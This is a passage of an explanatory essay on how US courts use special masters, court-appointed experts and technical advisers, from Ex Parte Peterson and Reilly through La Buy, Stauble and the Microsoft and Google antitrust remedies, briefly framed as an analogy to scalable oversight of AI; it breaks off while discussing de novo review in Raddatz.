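# Special masters and court-appointed technical advisers: how courts divide complex disputes, and what this shows about dividing tasks in AI oversight

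## What are special masters and technical advisers, and why do judges use them?

Special masters, court-appointed experts and technical advisers are outsiders whom a judge brings into a lawsuit to help with questions the judge lacks the time or knowledge to handle alone. US federal courts use all three, mostly in large or technical civil cases such as patent disputes, antitrust suits and mass claims that a drug or chemical made people ill. Some write a report that the parties can challenge, some testify and face cross-examination, and some talk to the judge in private. The judge remains responsible for the ruling, and so has to decide how much to rely on an answer that he or she may be unable to check fully.

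AI safety researchers face a similar problem. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise work they could not fully check on their own. One family of these methods, recursive task decomposition, splits a hard question into smaller and smaller subquestions until someone can answer or check each one directly. Someone must then combine the results into an answer to the original question. A judge who sends the accounts in a contract case to a special master, and reads the report before ruling, does something like one round of this. Courts are a useful comparison because they have worked this way for centuries, with opposing parties who have good reason to look for mistakes, and have kept written records of what happened.

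### The generalist judge and the paid experts

In a US civil case, the parties supply the evidence, choose the witnesses and make the arguments. The judge does not normally investigate. The judge decides questions of law and which evidence is admissible. A jury then finds the facts, or the judge does if there is no jury.

On technical questions, each side hires its own expert and looks for one whose opinion supports its case, so the two opinions tend to point in opposite directions. *Judges Cooperating with Scientists* (Hess, 2001) describes this as the usual result, which lawyers call the "battle of the experts". In 1901 Learned Hand, later a celebrated appeals judge, saw that courts hear experts because lay people do not know the subject, which also leaves lay people badly placed to say which of two experts is right. The problem is worse when one side can afford better witnesses than the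 other, as is often the case.

Federal judges must decide which scientific testimony a jury may hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), families blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for birth defects. They had lost in the lower courts because their experts' evidence lacked general acceptance among scientists, which was then a common test. The Supreme Court sent the case back and gave trial judges a broader duty to screen scientific testimony for relevance and reliability. As Hess summarizes the ruling, a judge may ask whether the theory has been tested and peer-reviewed, what error rate and controlling standards the technique has, and how widely scientists accept it. The Court still expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to counter most weak testimony that judges admitted.

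Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains this screening duty, and an amendment effective December 1, 2023 made it more explicit. The side offering an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The drafters made the change because some courts had let the jury decide whether the expert had enough data and had applied the methods reliably.

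So a judge needs a working understanding of the science even when a jury will decide the facts, and that takes time to acquire. Farrell, in *Special Masters*, a 1994 guide for federal judges, cites a Bendectin case from before *Daubert* in which the trial court held five days of hearings on whether one expert's epidemiological evidence was valid, then read extensive further submissions. Farrell suggested a special master with the right training could conduct such hearings and recommend a ruling.

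The stakes are higher in multidistrict litigation (MDL). When people across the country file federal suits that share questions of fact, a panel of seven federal judges can send the suits to one judge for pretrial work. That judge supervises discovery (the exchange of documents and testimony before trial), decides which experts may testify, and often encourages a settlement. Any remaining cases return to their home courts for trial, but most end before then. If the MDL judge excludes the plaintiffs' only experts on general causation (whether the product can cause the disease at all), thousands of claims may fail at once.

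The volume of material in a case can itself burden a judge. In the Agent Orange litigation, which Vietnam veterans brought against makers of the herbicide, the court appointed a master to handle discovery motions that involved 4 million documents and 2,000 claims of privilege, the right to withhold a document. Most of that work doesn't require scientific expertise. Drawing on interviews with twelve experienced masters, Farrell found that judges also wanted technical help with weighing the parties' scientific evidence, valuing claims for settlement, teaching the subject to whoever must decide the facts, and analyzing data such as statistics on discrimination.

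### Three offices

The label a judge gives to an outside helper determines what the parties can see and challenge.

A special master hears part of a case. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the appointment. The judge's order to the master, called a reference, must state the master's duties, the record the master has to keep, and when the master may speak privately with the judge or a party. Unless the order restricts these powers, a master can run the proceedings and compel witnesses to testify at evidentiary hearings. The master usually writes a report and recommendation. A party that disagrees with a finding files an objection, and the judge normally decides the disputed point afresh. *Masters in Complex Litigation & Amended Rule 53* (Ferleger, 2005), written by a special master, reports that many masters are lawyers, law professors or retired judges, but that courts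 increasingly appoint specialists in the subject of the dispute.

A court-appointed expert is a witness. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the expert must tell the parties of any findings, and each party may then question the expert under oath before trial, in a deposition. Either side or the judge may call the expert to testify, and both sides may cross-examine the expert. The parties may also call their own experts.

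A technical adviser explains the jargon and theory in the testimony and helps the judge think through the technical problems. The adviser does not hear evidence on the judge's behalf or give any. *Behind the Curtain* (Finnerty, Nickerson and Weida, 2016) compares the role to that of a law clerk, the young lawyer who assists a judge in chambers. The judge and adviser talk without the parties present, and a jury may never learn that the adviser exists.

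| | Special master | Court-appointed expert | Technical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Rule 53 | Rule 706 | The court's inherent power |
| What the person produces | Orders, or a report with findings and recommendations | Findings and testimony | Explanation and advice to the judge; no report required |
| Do the parties see it? | Yes, unless the judge orders otherwise | Yes | Usually not |
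| Can the parties question the person? | Rule 53 gives no right to do so; they object to the report and the judge must hear them | Yes, in a deposition and at trial | No |
| Who pays? | The parties, or a fund at stake in the case | In most civil cases the parties, in shares the judge sets | No single rule: sometimes public funds, often the parties |

These roles can overlap. Ferleger cites a human rights suit against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines, in which one man served as both master and court-appointed expert. He supervised depositions of 137 randomly selected claimants, reviewed the claim forms of all 9,541 class members, recommended damages for three groups of them, and then testified to the jury about his methods.

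Hess regards the court-appointed expert as a modest departure from the adversary system and the technical adviser as a much larger one. Nobody cross-examines the adviser, so only the judge can check the advice, and the judge sought it because they lacked knowledge of the subject. The judge could therefore miss a hidden bias or a one-sided account of a scientific dispute. Supporters of advisers reply that many good scientists dislike the courtroom and refuse to testify, and that a neutral specialist can help a judge see which of two hired experts is overstating the evidence.

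Another argument for masters, which Farrell reports, is that a judge without help gives up authority anyway, to the parties' own scientists. This is a fair point, but it supports masters better than advisers. A master's mistakes are in writing, where an opponent with money at stake can find them, while an adviser's may appear only in the judge's reasoning.

### From chancery to *Reilly*

Masters came to the United States from the English court of chancery, which sat without a jury and used them to report on evidence and accounts. Farrell notes that the practice may date from the reign of Henry VIII. Other English courts took advice less formally. In 1648 the King's Bench had to decide whether capture by pirates counted as a peril of the sea, which would excuse a carrier who had lost his customer's goods. The judges asked some merchants and the master of Trinity House, a corporation of experienced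 mariners. These advisers said that it did, and the carrier won.

Masters in American courts at first did mostly clerical work. Ferleger writes that by the late nineteenth century they routinely took evidence and made recommendations that did not bind the judge. Federal rules of 1912 let judges refer a case to a master only if it had some "exceptional condition", and the first version of Rule 53 kept that phrase in 1938. A 2003 revision reflected less hostility to masters and recognized their work before and after trial.

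The modern legal foundation for these appointments is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex Parte Peterson* (1920). The receiver of a coal company sued a customer for $21,014.43, based on an account of 298 items. The customer answered with an account of 402 items from 123 coal deliveries over eleven months, and counterclaimed for $9,999.10. The two sides' claims involved arguments about penalties, commissions, discounts and freight. The trial judge doubted that a jury could follow this and appointed an auditor over the plaintiff's objection.

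The auditor was to separate the items the parties agreed on from those they disputed, then hear witnesses and give an opinion on each disputed item. The plaintiff argued that this took away his constitutional right to a jury. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, with three justices dissenting. The auditor's report would count at trial as prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that is enough to prove a point unless the other side rebuts it. But both parties could still call and cross-examine every witness as if the report did not exist, and the jury would make the final decision. Justice Brandeis, who wrote the opinion, also expected the preliminary hearing to narrow the dispute, because parties who must go through their claims item by item tend to drop some of them.

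No statute authorized the appointment, so Brandeis based it on courts' inherent power to equip themselves with "appropriate instruments required for the performance of their duties". Later courts cited that sentence to justify technical advisers, whose work looks quite different from the coal auditor's. The auditor held a hearing with both sides present and filed a report for them to contest.

*Reilly v. United States* tested the limits of a judge's power to appoint a technical adviser. Heather Reilly suffered severe brain damage at birth in a Navy hospital in 1984 because of a doctor's negligence. The government admitted liability, so the court had only to decide damages, including the lifetime earnings she would lose because she would never be able to work. Experts for both sides testified about those lost earnings. The trial judge, Pettine (1988), wrote that he was untrained in economics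 and could not judge each side's objections to the other's variables, so he decided to find his own economist.

He did so without telling the lawyers. The first economist he called, a Brown University professor, asked whether the child was Heather Reilly, because her lawyer had already spoken to him about the case. The judge ended the conversation. A second economist declined, and Arthur Mead of the University of Rhode Island accepted. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Reilly v. U.S.* (Selya, 1988), the government found out only because one of its lawyers happened to call the same Brown professor. At a meeting in chambers, the government did not object, ask for the adviser's name or seek to question him. Judge Pettine held two short conferences with Mead and later awarded $11,037,964, including $1,104,641 for lost earning capacity. The government then challenged the appointment.

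The Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the appointment. Selya read Rule 706 as applying only to expert witnesses, so its guarantees of disclosure and cross-examination did not cover an adviser who gave no evidence. The court set its own conditions instead, which Finnerty and colleagues summarize. Judges should reserve advisers for "truly extraordinary cases". Before making the appointment, they should tell the parties, let them object on grounds such as bias or inexperience, and write a job description. At the end, the adviser should file an affidavit swearing that he or she kept to the job description, but does not have to file a report.

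The conditions respond to what went wrong, or nearly did, in the case itself. The Brown professor disclosed his link to the plaintiffs at once, but the court was relying on his candor, and notice to the parties would have been a better safeguard. The requirement that a case be "extraordinary" seems to restrict judges less, since economists often testify about lost earnings in injury suits and the court still found that this case qualified. The firmer limits are on what an adviser may do. As Hess reads the decision, an adviser may not brief the judge on the law or go out and gather facts, because someone who is not a judge would then be doing part of the judging.

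## Which questions may a judge hand over, and what have antitrust cases shown?

The concern in *Reilly*, that someone who is not a judge might do part of the judging, applies even more to special masters, because a master can hear witnesses and recommend who should win. Federal courts therefore limit what a judge may refer to a master. The limits depend mainly on whether the parties consent and whether the question decides who is liable. They depend much less on how difficult the question is, even though difficulty is often why a judge wants help. Several of the leading decisions come from antitrust suits, which tend to be long and involve contested economics. Many recent antitrust suits also concern software that few judges could examine themselves.

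### The grounds for appointing a master

Under Rule 53(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can give a master any duty the parties consent to. *Navigating the Use of Masters* (Saferight and Dzialo, 2023) notes that a master may not conduct a jury trial even with consent, so parties who want a master to try their case must first waive the jury.

Without the parties' consent, a judge may ask a master to hold trial hearings and recommend findings only on issues that the judge will decide without a jury. There must also be "some exceptional condition", or a need for an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages. A judge may also refer work that comes before or after the trial, such as disputes over documents or checks on whether a defendant is obeying an order, but only if no available judge in the district could do it effectively and in time. Those judges include magistrate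 judges, the full-time judicial officers who assist federal trial judges.

In *Referring Discovery Tasks to Special Masters*, Brazil (2018) used the minutes of the committee that drafted the original rules to argue that neither Rule 53 nor any other rule gave judges the power to refer discovery. Judges had long done so anyway, and the 2003 revision added the practice to the rule, according to a memorandum from the Colorado Judicial Branch. The revision also made the rule stricter for jury cases, where judges could previously refer complicated issues but now need the parties' consent or a statute. A judge probably could not appoint the coal auditor in *Peterson* today if a party objected, because the auditor's report was meant for a jury.

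The main reason for the limits is Article III of the US Constitution, which reserves federal judicial power for judges who hold office for life and whose pay Congress cannot cut. These protections make it hard to punish a judge for an unpopular ruling. Masters lack them. They work from case to case, often at the parties' expense, and may hope for further appointments. The Constitution also guarantees a jury in many civil cases, and a judge cannot avoid that guarantee by sending the evidence to a master. Each party has a personal right to have a judge decide the dispute, but can waive it, so judges can delegate much more when the parties consent.

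### *La Buy* and the argument from complexity

The leading decision on referring cases to a master without the parties' consent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *La Buy v. Howes Leather Co., Inc.* (1957). Walter La Buy, a federal trial judge in Chicago, was handling two private antitrust suits, one with 87 plaintiffs and the other with six. He had ruled on preliminary motions in them for years. When the parties asked for trial dates and told him that one of the trials would take six weeks, he sent both cases to a master on his own initiative. The master was to hold the hearings and prepare findings of fact and conclusions of law. La Buy cited his extremely congested calendar, the complexity of the cases, and the time needed to try them.

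According to *Federal Procedure*, a short note in the *Michigan Law Review*, all the parties asked La Buy to withdraw the orders, and he refused. The defendants then asked the appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an order compelling a judge to do what the law requires. Appeals courts rarely step in this way before a case is over, but this one did, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision by five votes to four.

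The majority called the references "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". A master's job is to help a judge with particular duties as they come up, and La Buy had handed over the whole trial. Neither a crowded calendar nor the length of the trials was exceptional enough to justify that. The majority thought that if the questions of fact and law were unusually hard, the parties had all the more need of an experienced judge. A master is a temporary substitute and usually has little experience of judging. The Court did accept that once a judge had found the defendants liable, a master could take the detailed evidence about each plaintiff's losses and add them up.

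Bloomberg Law's *The When and the Whether* reports that judges found the "exceptional" test hard to meet after *La Buy*, particularly when the parties refused to consent. But the Court's point about experience does not always apply, because some masters are retired judges who have tried more cases than the judge appointing them.

### *Stauble* and the core of a case

The First Circuit's *Stauble v. Warrob, Inc.* (1992), a business dispute rather than an antitrust case, involved a master of that kind. Alfred Stauble, a shareholder and director of two small companies, sued another shareholder, several directors and some related companies in 1978. He alleged, among other things, that they had diverted the companies' assets and opportunities. After the parties had quarreled over discovery for two years, the trial judge appointed a retired chief judge of the Massachusetts Superior Court to manage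 it. Nobody objected or questioned the master's credentials. In 1986, when the case was ready for trial, the judge sent the trial to the same master, and the defendants objected immediately.

The trial judge had better reasons than La Buy. The master already knew the enormous record from his years of supervising discovery, so he could try the case more efficiently. Damages would require a full accounting. The judge also wanted one person to hear everything, because he thought the facts were too bound up with the law, and liability with damages, to split the case sensibly.

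The master heard the case over about 35 trial days and received more than 400 exhibits. Much depended on what the defendants had known and intended, so he had to decide which witnesses to believe. He found against the defendants and recommended a judgment of $756,206.41. The trial judge, who had heard none of the witnesses, adopted the whole report in less than two pages. He gave it a "strong presumption of validity" and did not discuss the defendants' detailed objections.

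The First Circuit threw out the judgment and ordered a new trial. Judge Selya, who had also written the *Reilly* opinion, held that Article III forbids a judge to refer fundamental questions of liability to a master when a party objects. He compared the tasks a judge may hand over to "table setting and table clearing", and liability to the meal. A master can supervise discovery or investigate whether a case should proceed as a class action before trial, and carry out an accounting or oversee compliance afterwards. Selya also rejected the argument that liability and damages were too intertwined to separate, because he considered this a form of complexity, which *La Buy* had already rejected as a reason for referring a case.

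This answer was expensive because the suit was fourteen years old and the trial court had awarded Stauble's lawyers more than $900,000, which was more than the damages. The defendants had asked the First Circuit to stop the reference before the trial began, and it had declined. Selya plainly regretted the waste, but he did not think the appeals court could fix it by deciding the case itself. On several key points the testimony could support either side, and a court with only the written record could not tell which witnesses were truthful.

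Other appeals courts had reached similar conclusions, though they disagreed on some points. The Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Armco, Inc* (1985) summarizes a pollution case in which the Eighth Circuit barred a master from presiding over the trial on the merits but allowed the same master to handle damages and pretrial matters. The pretrial matters included motions for summary judgment, in which a party asks to win without a trial. In 1987, the Sixth Circuit did not let a master decide such motions, because they can end the case. The Second Circuit had earlier approved referring liability to a master over an objection, in a 1977 contract dispute that depended heavily on classified material. That decision came before a 1982 Supreme Court ruling that made judges more careful about Article III.

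### Microsoft and the law professor

The best-known attempt to refer a technology case to a master came in the US government's dispute with Microsoft over its web browser. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998) explains that Microsoft had settled an earlier antitrust suit by accepting a consent decree, a negotiated agreement that a court can enforce as an order. The decree barred Microsoft from requiring computer makers who licensed Windows to license another product as well, but allowed it to develop "integrated products". Microsoft then required computer makers who wanted Windows 95 to also take its browser, Internet Explorer. The Justice Department considered this a violation, and Microsoft argued that Windows and the browser were a single integrated product.

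In December 1997 the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, decided that the decree was too ambiguous for him to hold Microsoft in contempt. He temporarily barred Microsoft from tying the browser to Windows and appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who wrote about the internet, as special master. Lessig was to supervise discovery, take evidence, and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law.

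Microsoft (1997) asked Jackson to revoke the appointment, arguing, among other things, that the parties should have been able to look into a candidate's possible biases beforehand. It then went to the appeals court. In its *Response of the United States to Microsoft Corporation's Petition* (1998), the Justice Department argued that courts clearly accept a master who is expert in both law and technology when a dispute involves both, and noted that Microsoft acknowledged Lessig's background. It also stressed that the case was urgent and argued that a purely technical expert could not have supervised the fast discovery it needed. The appeals court suspended all proceedings before Lessig on February 2, 1998 (Microsoft, 1998), and in June it ordered Jackson to end the reference.

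Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the court, addressed three defenses of the appointment. One was the government's comparison of Lessig's work to that of masters who supervise compliance with an order, which courts have long accepted. Williams replied that what the decree required was still undecided. Lessig would have been helping to determine the parties' rights, so the case was no more "remedial" than any other contract dispute that a judge decides.

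The government also relied on the technical complexity of the case. Williams thought the decree was written in plain English, so its meaning was not a technical question. In his view, any doubt about it came from what the two sides had wanted when they negotiated it. He also reasoned that if *La Buy* was not exceptional, with more than fifty depositions and intricate monopolization claims, there was no reason to treat this case as especially complicated.

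The last defense was that Jackson could still review Lessig's proposals without deferring to them. Williams found no promise of such review in the order. In any case, Rule 53 then required judges in nonjury cases to accept a master's factual findings unless they were clearly erroneous. The 2003 revision removed that requirement, so this part of the opinion matters less now. The Article III problem remains, and *Stauble* shows that a judge who promises a fresh review may not carry it out.

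Williams suggested that if the case did lead into "deep technological mysteries", Jackson could instead appoint a neutral expert witness under Rule 706, whom both sides could cross-examine. Williams considered that far better than deputizing a "vice-judge" without notice to the parties. The suggestion makes sense for the engineering, but it would not cover everything Lessig was supposed to do, because an expert witness cannot run discovery or help a busy judge organize a case.

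The appeals court also reduced the need for technical help by interpreting the decree itself. It considered a product integrated if combining the parts gave advantages that a customer could not get by buying them separately and putting them together. Judges applying this test were to defer heavily to the company's design choices. Williams doubted that courts could evaluate high-tech products well, and he feared the harm their mistakes could do. On the evidence so far, he was inclined to think that Windows 95 and Internet Explorer passed the test. Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in part, would have asked whether the benefits of the combination were large enough to justify extending Microsoft's monopoly into another market. That question is much harder for a judge to answer without help, and the majority could say that the case did not need a software expert partly because it had chosen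 an easier one.

Jackson himself went on to try the government's larger monopolization case against Microsoft. He later invited Lessig to file a friend-of-the-court brief, which Microsoft could read and answer like any other.

### The case for handing over more

Supporters of masters have several arguments that these decisions do not fully answer. The main one, as Farrell reports it, is that modern caseloads leave judges no practical alternative, and that Article III is satisfied as long as the judge limits the master's authority, supervises the work and makes the final decision. The court in *Stauble* answered that a judge who approves a report without examining the evidence has not really made the final decision. This is persuasive where the outcome depends on which witnesses to believe, but less so where a judge could check the question from documents in an afternoon. Courts have made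 little effort to distinguish the two situations.

Supporters can also point out that masters may know the field. Farrell describes a class action over layoffs and plant closings in which the judge appointed an economics expert, who also knew about computers, to determine facts about causation that bore on liability. The master went back and forth between the parties, who eventually settled. In *Stauble*, Selya cited a case in which the trial judge said he understood nothing about patent or trademark law and did not intend to learn. The appeals court did not accept this as a reason to send the whole case to a master. An expert can help a judge understand a question, but a judge who would rather not learn the subject will find it hard to notice when the expert is wrong.

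The Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals, whose members do this work and so benefit from its spread, argues that the 2003 revision in effect ended the old view that courts should avoid masters. That seems right for work before and after trial, but the limits on masters' trial findings without the parties' consent remain. Decisions such as *Stauble* also rest on the Constitution, which a rules committee cannot change.

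### What antitrust judges did hand over

The Justice Department's 1974 suit to break up AT&T, the telephone monopoly, shows how much a judge can delegate while still deciding the case. Judge Harold Greene took over the case in 1978. The allegations covered decades of conduct in local and long-distance service and telephone equipment. Greene required each side to file a statement of its contentions and evidence, then more detailed versions. Each side had to respond to the other's claims, so that they could see which facts they disputed.

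Two law professors, Geoffrey Hazard and Paul Rice, served as special masters. They handled discovery disputes and privilege claims, and supervised the narrowing of the issues. The parties worked through the allegations piece by piece, writing down what they agreed on and what remained for trial. Greene then heard the disputed evidence himself, starting in 1981. The parties settled in January 1982, before he reached a final decision, and the settlement split up the company.

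Masters can press both sides to be specific, which would be awkward for the judge who will later decide the case. They have to read drafts, reject vague answers and sit through negotiations, and they may hear concessions that a party would want kept from the judge. Mistakes at this stage are also easier to correct. If a master wrongly treats a fact as disputed, the trial takes longer. A fact that both sides wrongly accept is more dangerous because neither has a reason to raise it again, though each had a chance to object.

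Farrell describes a similar method in a suit over Native American fishing rights in Lake Michigan. The master got the parties to pool their scientific information and agree on facts about where fish spawned and migrated. The parties also hired a neutral specialist, who helped their biologists and the master build a computer model to compare possible settlements. Here too the master worked on the facts, which the parties could use to decide whether to settle.

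### Engineers after the verdict

A court may need technical help for years after it finds a defendant liable. The government's larger case against Microsoft ended in a November 2002 judgment based mostly on a settlement. Microsoft had to license certain communications protocols, the rules that Windows computers use to exchange information with servers, so that rival companies could build servers that worked properly with Windows. The rivals needed accurate documentation, and only someone who understood the software could tell whether Microsoft had supplied it.

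The judgment therefore set up a technical committee of three software experts. The government side chose one, Microsoft chose one, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which could hire staff and consultants, inspect source code and interview Microsoft employees. Its members, Harry Saal, Franklin Fite and Edward Stritter, worked with engineers who tested the documentation. One method was to write software from the documentation alone. If the program failed to communicate properly with Windows, or the engineers had to guess, they had probably found a gap or an error, and Microsoft had to fix it.

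The problems were bad enough that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation. The same agreement extended the protocol part of the judgment by two years, from November 2007 to November 2009. In January 2008 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the remaining provisions to the same date, at the request of a group of states and over Microsoft's objection. She relied heavily on the long delay in producing complete and usable documentation. A further extension in 2009 kept the judgment in force until May 2011, more than eight years after it began.

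The committee was more useful for getting defects fixed than for proving that Microsoft had done wrong. It could find a defect, but it could not decide whether Microsoft had broken the judgment. The government also could not use the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding or call its members to testify. This may have made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk to the committee, but in a serious dispute the government would have had to prove the defect again with other evidence.

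Judge Amit Mehta included a similar body, a technical committee, in his 2025 judgment against Google. He had found in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The committee is to help carry out the judgment, and is to include experts in fields such as software engineering, information retrieval, artificial intelligence, economics and data privacy. Its work includes questions on which Google and its competitors have opposite interests, such as how much data Google can withhold on privacy grounds.

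Both the finding against Google and the remedy are before the appeals court. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported on July 30 that the government plaintiffs want the court to uphold the finding that Google monopolized search. They also want it to reverse the part of the remedy that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. A ruling for either side could change or eliminate what the committee has to supervise.

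In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled on the remedy for Google's monopoly in advertising technology, the software that runs auctions for ad space on websites. CNA's *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* (2026) reports that she told Google to loosen its auction rules and appoint an internal antitrust compliance monitor, but did not order a break-up. The restrictions last six years and bar Google from favoring its own ad technology, according to The News International's *Google adtech faces 6 years of restrictions after antitrust trial* (2026). An internal monitor should learn how the auctions work more easily than an outsider would. The disadvantage is that Google appoints the monitor, whereas the government side had a say in who sat on Microsoft's committee.

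*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) criticizes both judges for leaving Google with the means to harm competition. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. The choice between a break-up and rules also affects how much a court must delegate. A break-up raises hard technical questions while the company is being divided, but far fewer afterward. Rules about how a company must run its software raise new questions whenever the software changes, and the judge will usually need someone else to look into them.

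### Sorting the questions in one case

An invented example shows which questions these decisions let a judge hand over. Calder sells scheduling software to hospitals, and Finch sells an add-on that assigns nurses to shifts. Calder brings out a competing add-on and changes its scheduling software, and Finch's product stops working. Finch sues for monopolization and asks for damages and an order to restore access. Both sides waive a jury, but neither consents to a master. To win, Finch must show that Calder has monopoly power in some market, and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product.

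| Question | May the judge hand it to a master? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are 3,000 of Calder's emails privileged? | Yes, if no judge or magistrate judge can do it in time | Pretrial work |
| Which sales figures do both sides accept? | Yes, on the same condition | Pretrial work; the parties make the agreement |
| Which products compete with Calder's, and does Calder have monopoly power? | No | Part of liability |
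| Did Calder's change disable Finch's add-on? | No, but a neutral expert may testify | Part of liability |
| Did the change make Calder's software better? | No, but a neutral expert may testify | Part of liability |
| Are Calder's managers telling the truth about why they made it? | No | Part of liability, and depends on seeing the witnesses |
| Did Calder break antitrust law? | No | The central legal question |
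| How much money did Finch lose? | Yes, once the judge has found Calder liable | Difficult damages calculation |
| Does Finch's add-on work again after the judge's order? | Yes, if no judge or magistrate judge can do it in time | Post-trial work |
| Should the judge punish Calder for disobeying the order? | No, though a master may investigate and report | The judge enforces the order |

The judge has to decide which products belong in the market before a master can calculate Calder's share of it. The judge could ask the master to calculate the share under each side's definition, which would keep the master out of the dispute, but this works only if the parties have proposed few definitions.

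Whether a judge may hand over an engineering test can also depend on when it is run. Before the judgment, an engineer who checks whether Finch's add-on works with Calder's software is producing evidence about liability, so both sides must be able to cross-examine the engineer, and the judge must decide what the result proves. After the judgment, a master can run the same test to see whether Calder has complied.

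## How does a judge check a delegated finding?

When a party objects to a special master's finding of fact or law, Rule 53 now requires the judge, with a few exceptions, to decide the point afresh. Approving the report over an objection with barely a comment, as the trial judge did in *Stauble*, is not enough. This review works well when a party notices a mistake and has a reason to object, but if nobody objects, the judge may adopt the mistake without ever looking at it.

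### From the appointing order to the report

The first checks come before the master makes any findings. The judge must tell the parties about the planned appointment and hear their views, and any party may suggest candidates. The person chosen must file an affidavit disclosing any connection to the case that would disqualify a judge. This would have addressed one of Microsoft's complaints about Lessig's appointment.

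The appointing order must set out the master's duties, any limits on the master's powers, the record to be kept, the deadlines, the terms of pay, and the standards the judge will use to review the work. A judge cannot check a finding without the evidence behind it, so a master who finds facts from evidence must file a complete record of the evidence he or she considered. The committee that drafted the 2003 revision called this requirement basic in its notes. A master who only helps the parties negotiate may not need such a record.

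The committee also advised judges to use the order to prohibit private conversations between judge and master in most cases, so that the parties know who is deciding what. It accepted exceptions, such as when a master coordinates several proceedings and needs to discuss logistics. A ban also helps a master trying to settle the case, because the parties will speak more freely if they know the judge won't hear what they say.

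When the work is finished, the master files a report and sends each party a copy, unless the judge orders otherwise. The committee suggested that some masters show the parties a draft first, which is an easy way to catch wrong dates and bad arithmetic. The master also supplies the parts of the record that he or she considers relevant. The parties may add other parts, and they can ask to submit new evidence. If the parties could not add to the record, a master could leave out the documents that most undermine a finding, and the judge might not know they existed.

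### Objections and the judge's options

A party has 21 days after receiving the report to file objections, unless the judge sets a different deadline. Until 2003 the limit was ten days, which the committee thought might be too short for a complex report. A judge may excuse a late objection.

Parties who object to a magistrate judge's report must "pinpoint" the findings they dispute, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. If an objection is too vague, the judge may review the finding only for clear error or treat the objection as waived, so a party gains little by saying only that the whole report is wrong.

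The judge must give the parties a chance to be heard before acting on the master's report. Written arguments can be enough, though the judge may also take new evidence. The judge can then adopt the report, modify it, reject all or part of it, or send it back with instructions. Suppose a master has calculated a company's lost profits. If the master used the wrong interest rate, the judge can correct the figure. If the master left out a major customer without explaining why, it may be better to send the report back, because the master already knows the accounts. If the master relied on a contract that never took effect, the judge may have to reject the calculation.

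How closely the judge must look at a disputed point depends on what kind of point it is.

| Disputed point | Normal standard | Can it be changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of fact | De novo: the judge decides afresh | Yes, if the parties agree and the judge approves. They can choose clear-error review. They can also make the findings final if the master was appointed by consent or for pretrial or post-trial work |
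| Conclusion of law | De novo | No |
| Procedural ruling, such as a hearing schedule | Abuse of discretion: the ruling stands unless it was unreasonable | Yes, in the appointing order |

Under clear-error review, a finding stands unless the judge is firmly convinced that it is mistaken. The committee thought this was better suited to side issues, such as the facts behind a claim that a document is privileged, than to facts that decide the case. A judge who has approved an agreement to use clear-error review can later withdraw that approval and decide the facts afresh.

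### The 2003 change

Until December 2003, judges in nonjury cases reviewed a master's findings of fact under the clear-error standard that troubled Judge Williams in the *Microsoft* case. The change since then matters most in close cases. Suppose a master finds that a delay cost a builder $400,000, and the judge reads the invoices and thinks $350,000 is slightly better supported. Under the old rule, the judge had to keep the master's figure. Now, if a party objects, the judge must use the figure he or she finds more convincing.

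Even the old rule required real work from the judge, as Brown (1963) explained for the Fifth Circuit in *W.R.B. Corporation v. Odell Geer*. A contractor on a government construction project sued two subcontractors for overpayments, and they counterclaimed. The trial judge sent the accounts to a master without objection. The hearings lasted about seven days and produced more than 1,000 pages of testimony and other proceedings, plus some 2,000 sheets of exhibits. The master then fell gravely ill, and a successor wrote the reports from the written record.

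The contractor filed detailed objections. At the hearing on them, its lawyer conceded that there was "substantial evidence" for the findings, meaning only that the other side had some evidence. The judge took this as a reason to let the findings stand. The Fifth Circuit sent the cases back because the judge should also have considered the opposing evidence and asked whether the findings were right. Brown wrote that lawyers can point the judge to the disputed issues and the relevant pages, but that the judge cannot leave the whole burden to them. The contractor also complained, for the first time on appeal, that the second master had never heard the witnesses, and the court rejected the complaint.

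The drafting committee considered several ways to replace the old standard and published two versions for comment, which Levi (2002) describes in *Report of the Civil Rules Advisory Committee*. One would have let the judge choose clear-error review in the appointing order. The other would have kept clear-error review for facts that did not go to the substance of the dispute, as in magistrate-judge practice. The committee settled on a stricter form of the first, in which a judge cannot lower the standard unless the parties agree. Levi, who chaired the committee, attributed this choice to appeals court decisions that doubted how much responsibility an Article III judge could delegate. An earlier draft of the committee's notes gave another reason for caution, which was that masters, unlike public judicial officers, cannot be presumed to be able, experienced and neutral.

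The standards have not changed since then. The proposals in the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) concern other rules, such as Rule 55 on defaults.

### What "de novo" leaves out

Two Supreme Court decisions show that de novo review can involve less checking than the phrase suggests. Both concern magistrates, now called magistrate judges. The statute on magistrates also required judges to decide de novo any point a party objected to, so the reasoning should largely apply to masters.

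*United States v. Raddatz* (1980) began with a man charged with illegally receiving a gun. He asked the court to exclude his statements to federal agents, saying they had promised to have the charges dropped if he cooperated. The agents denied it. A magistrate heard the witnesses and believed the agents. The trial judge read the transcript, heard the lawyers' arguments and accepted the magistrate's recommendation without hearing any of the witnesses. An appeals court ruled that this was unfair, because the outcome depended on who was telling the truth.

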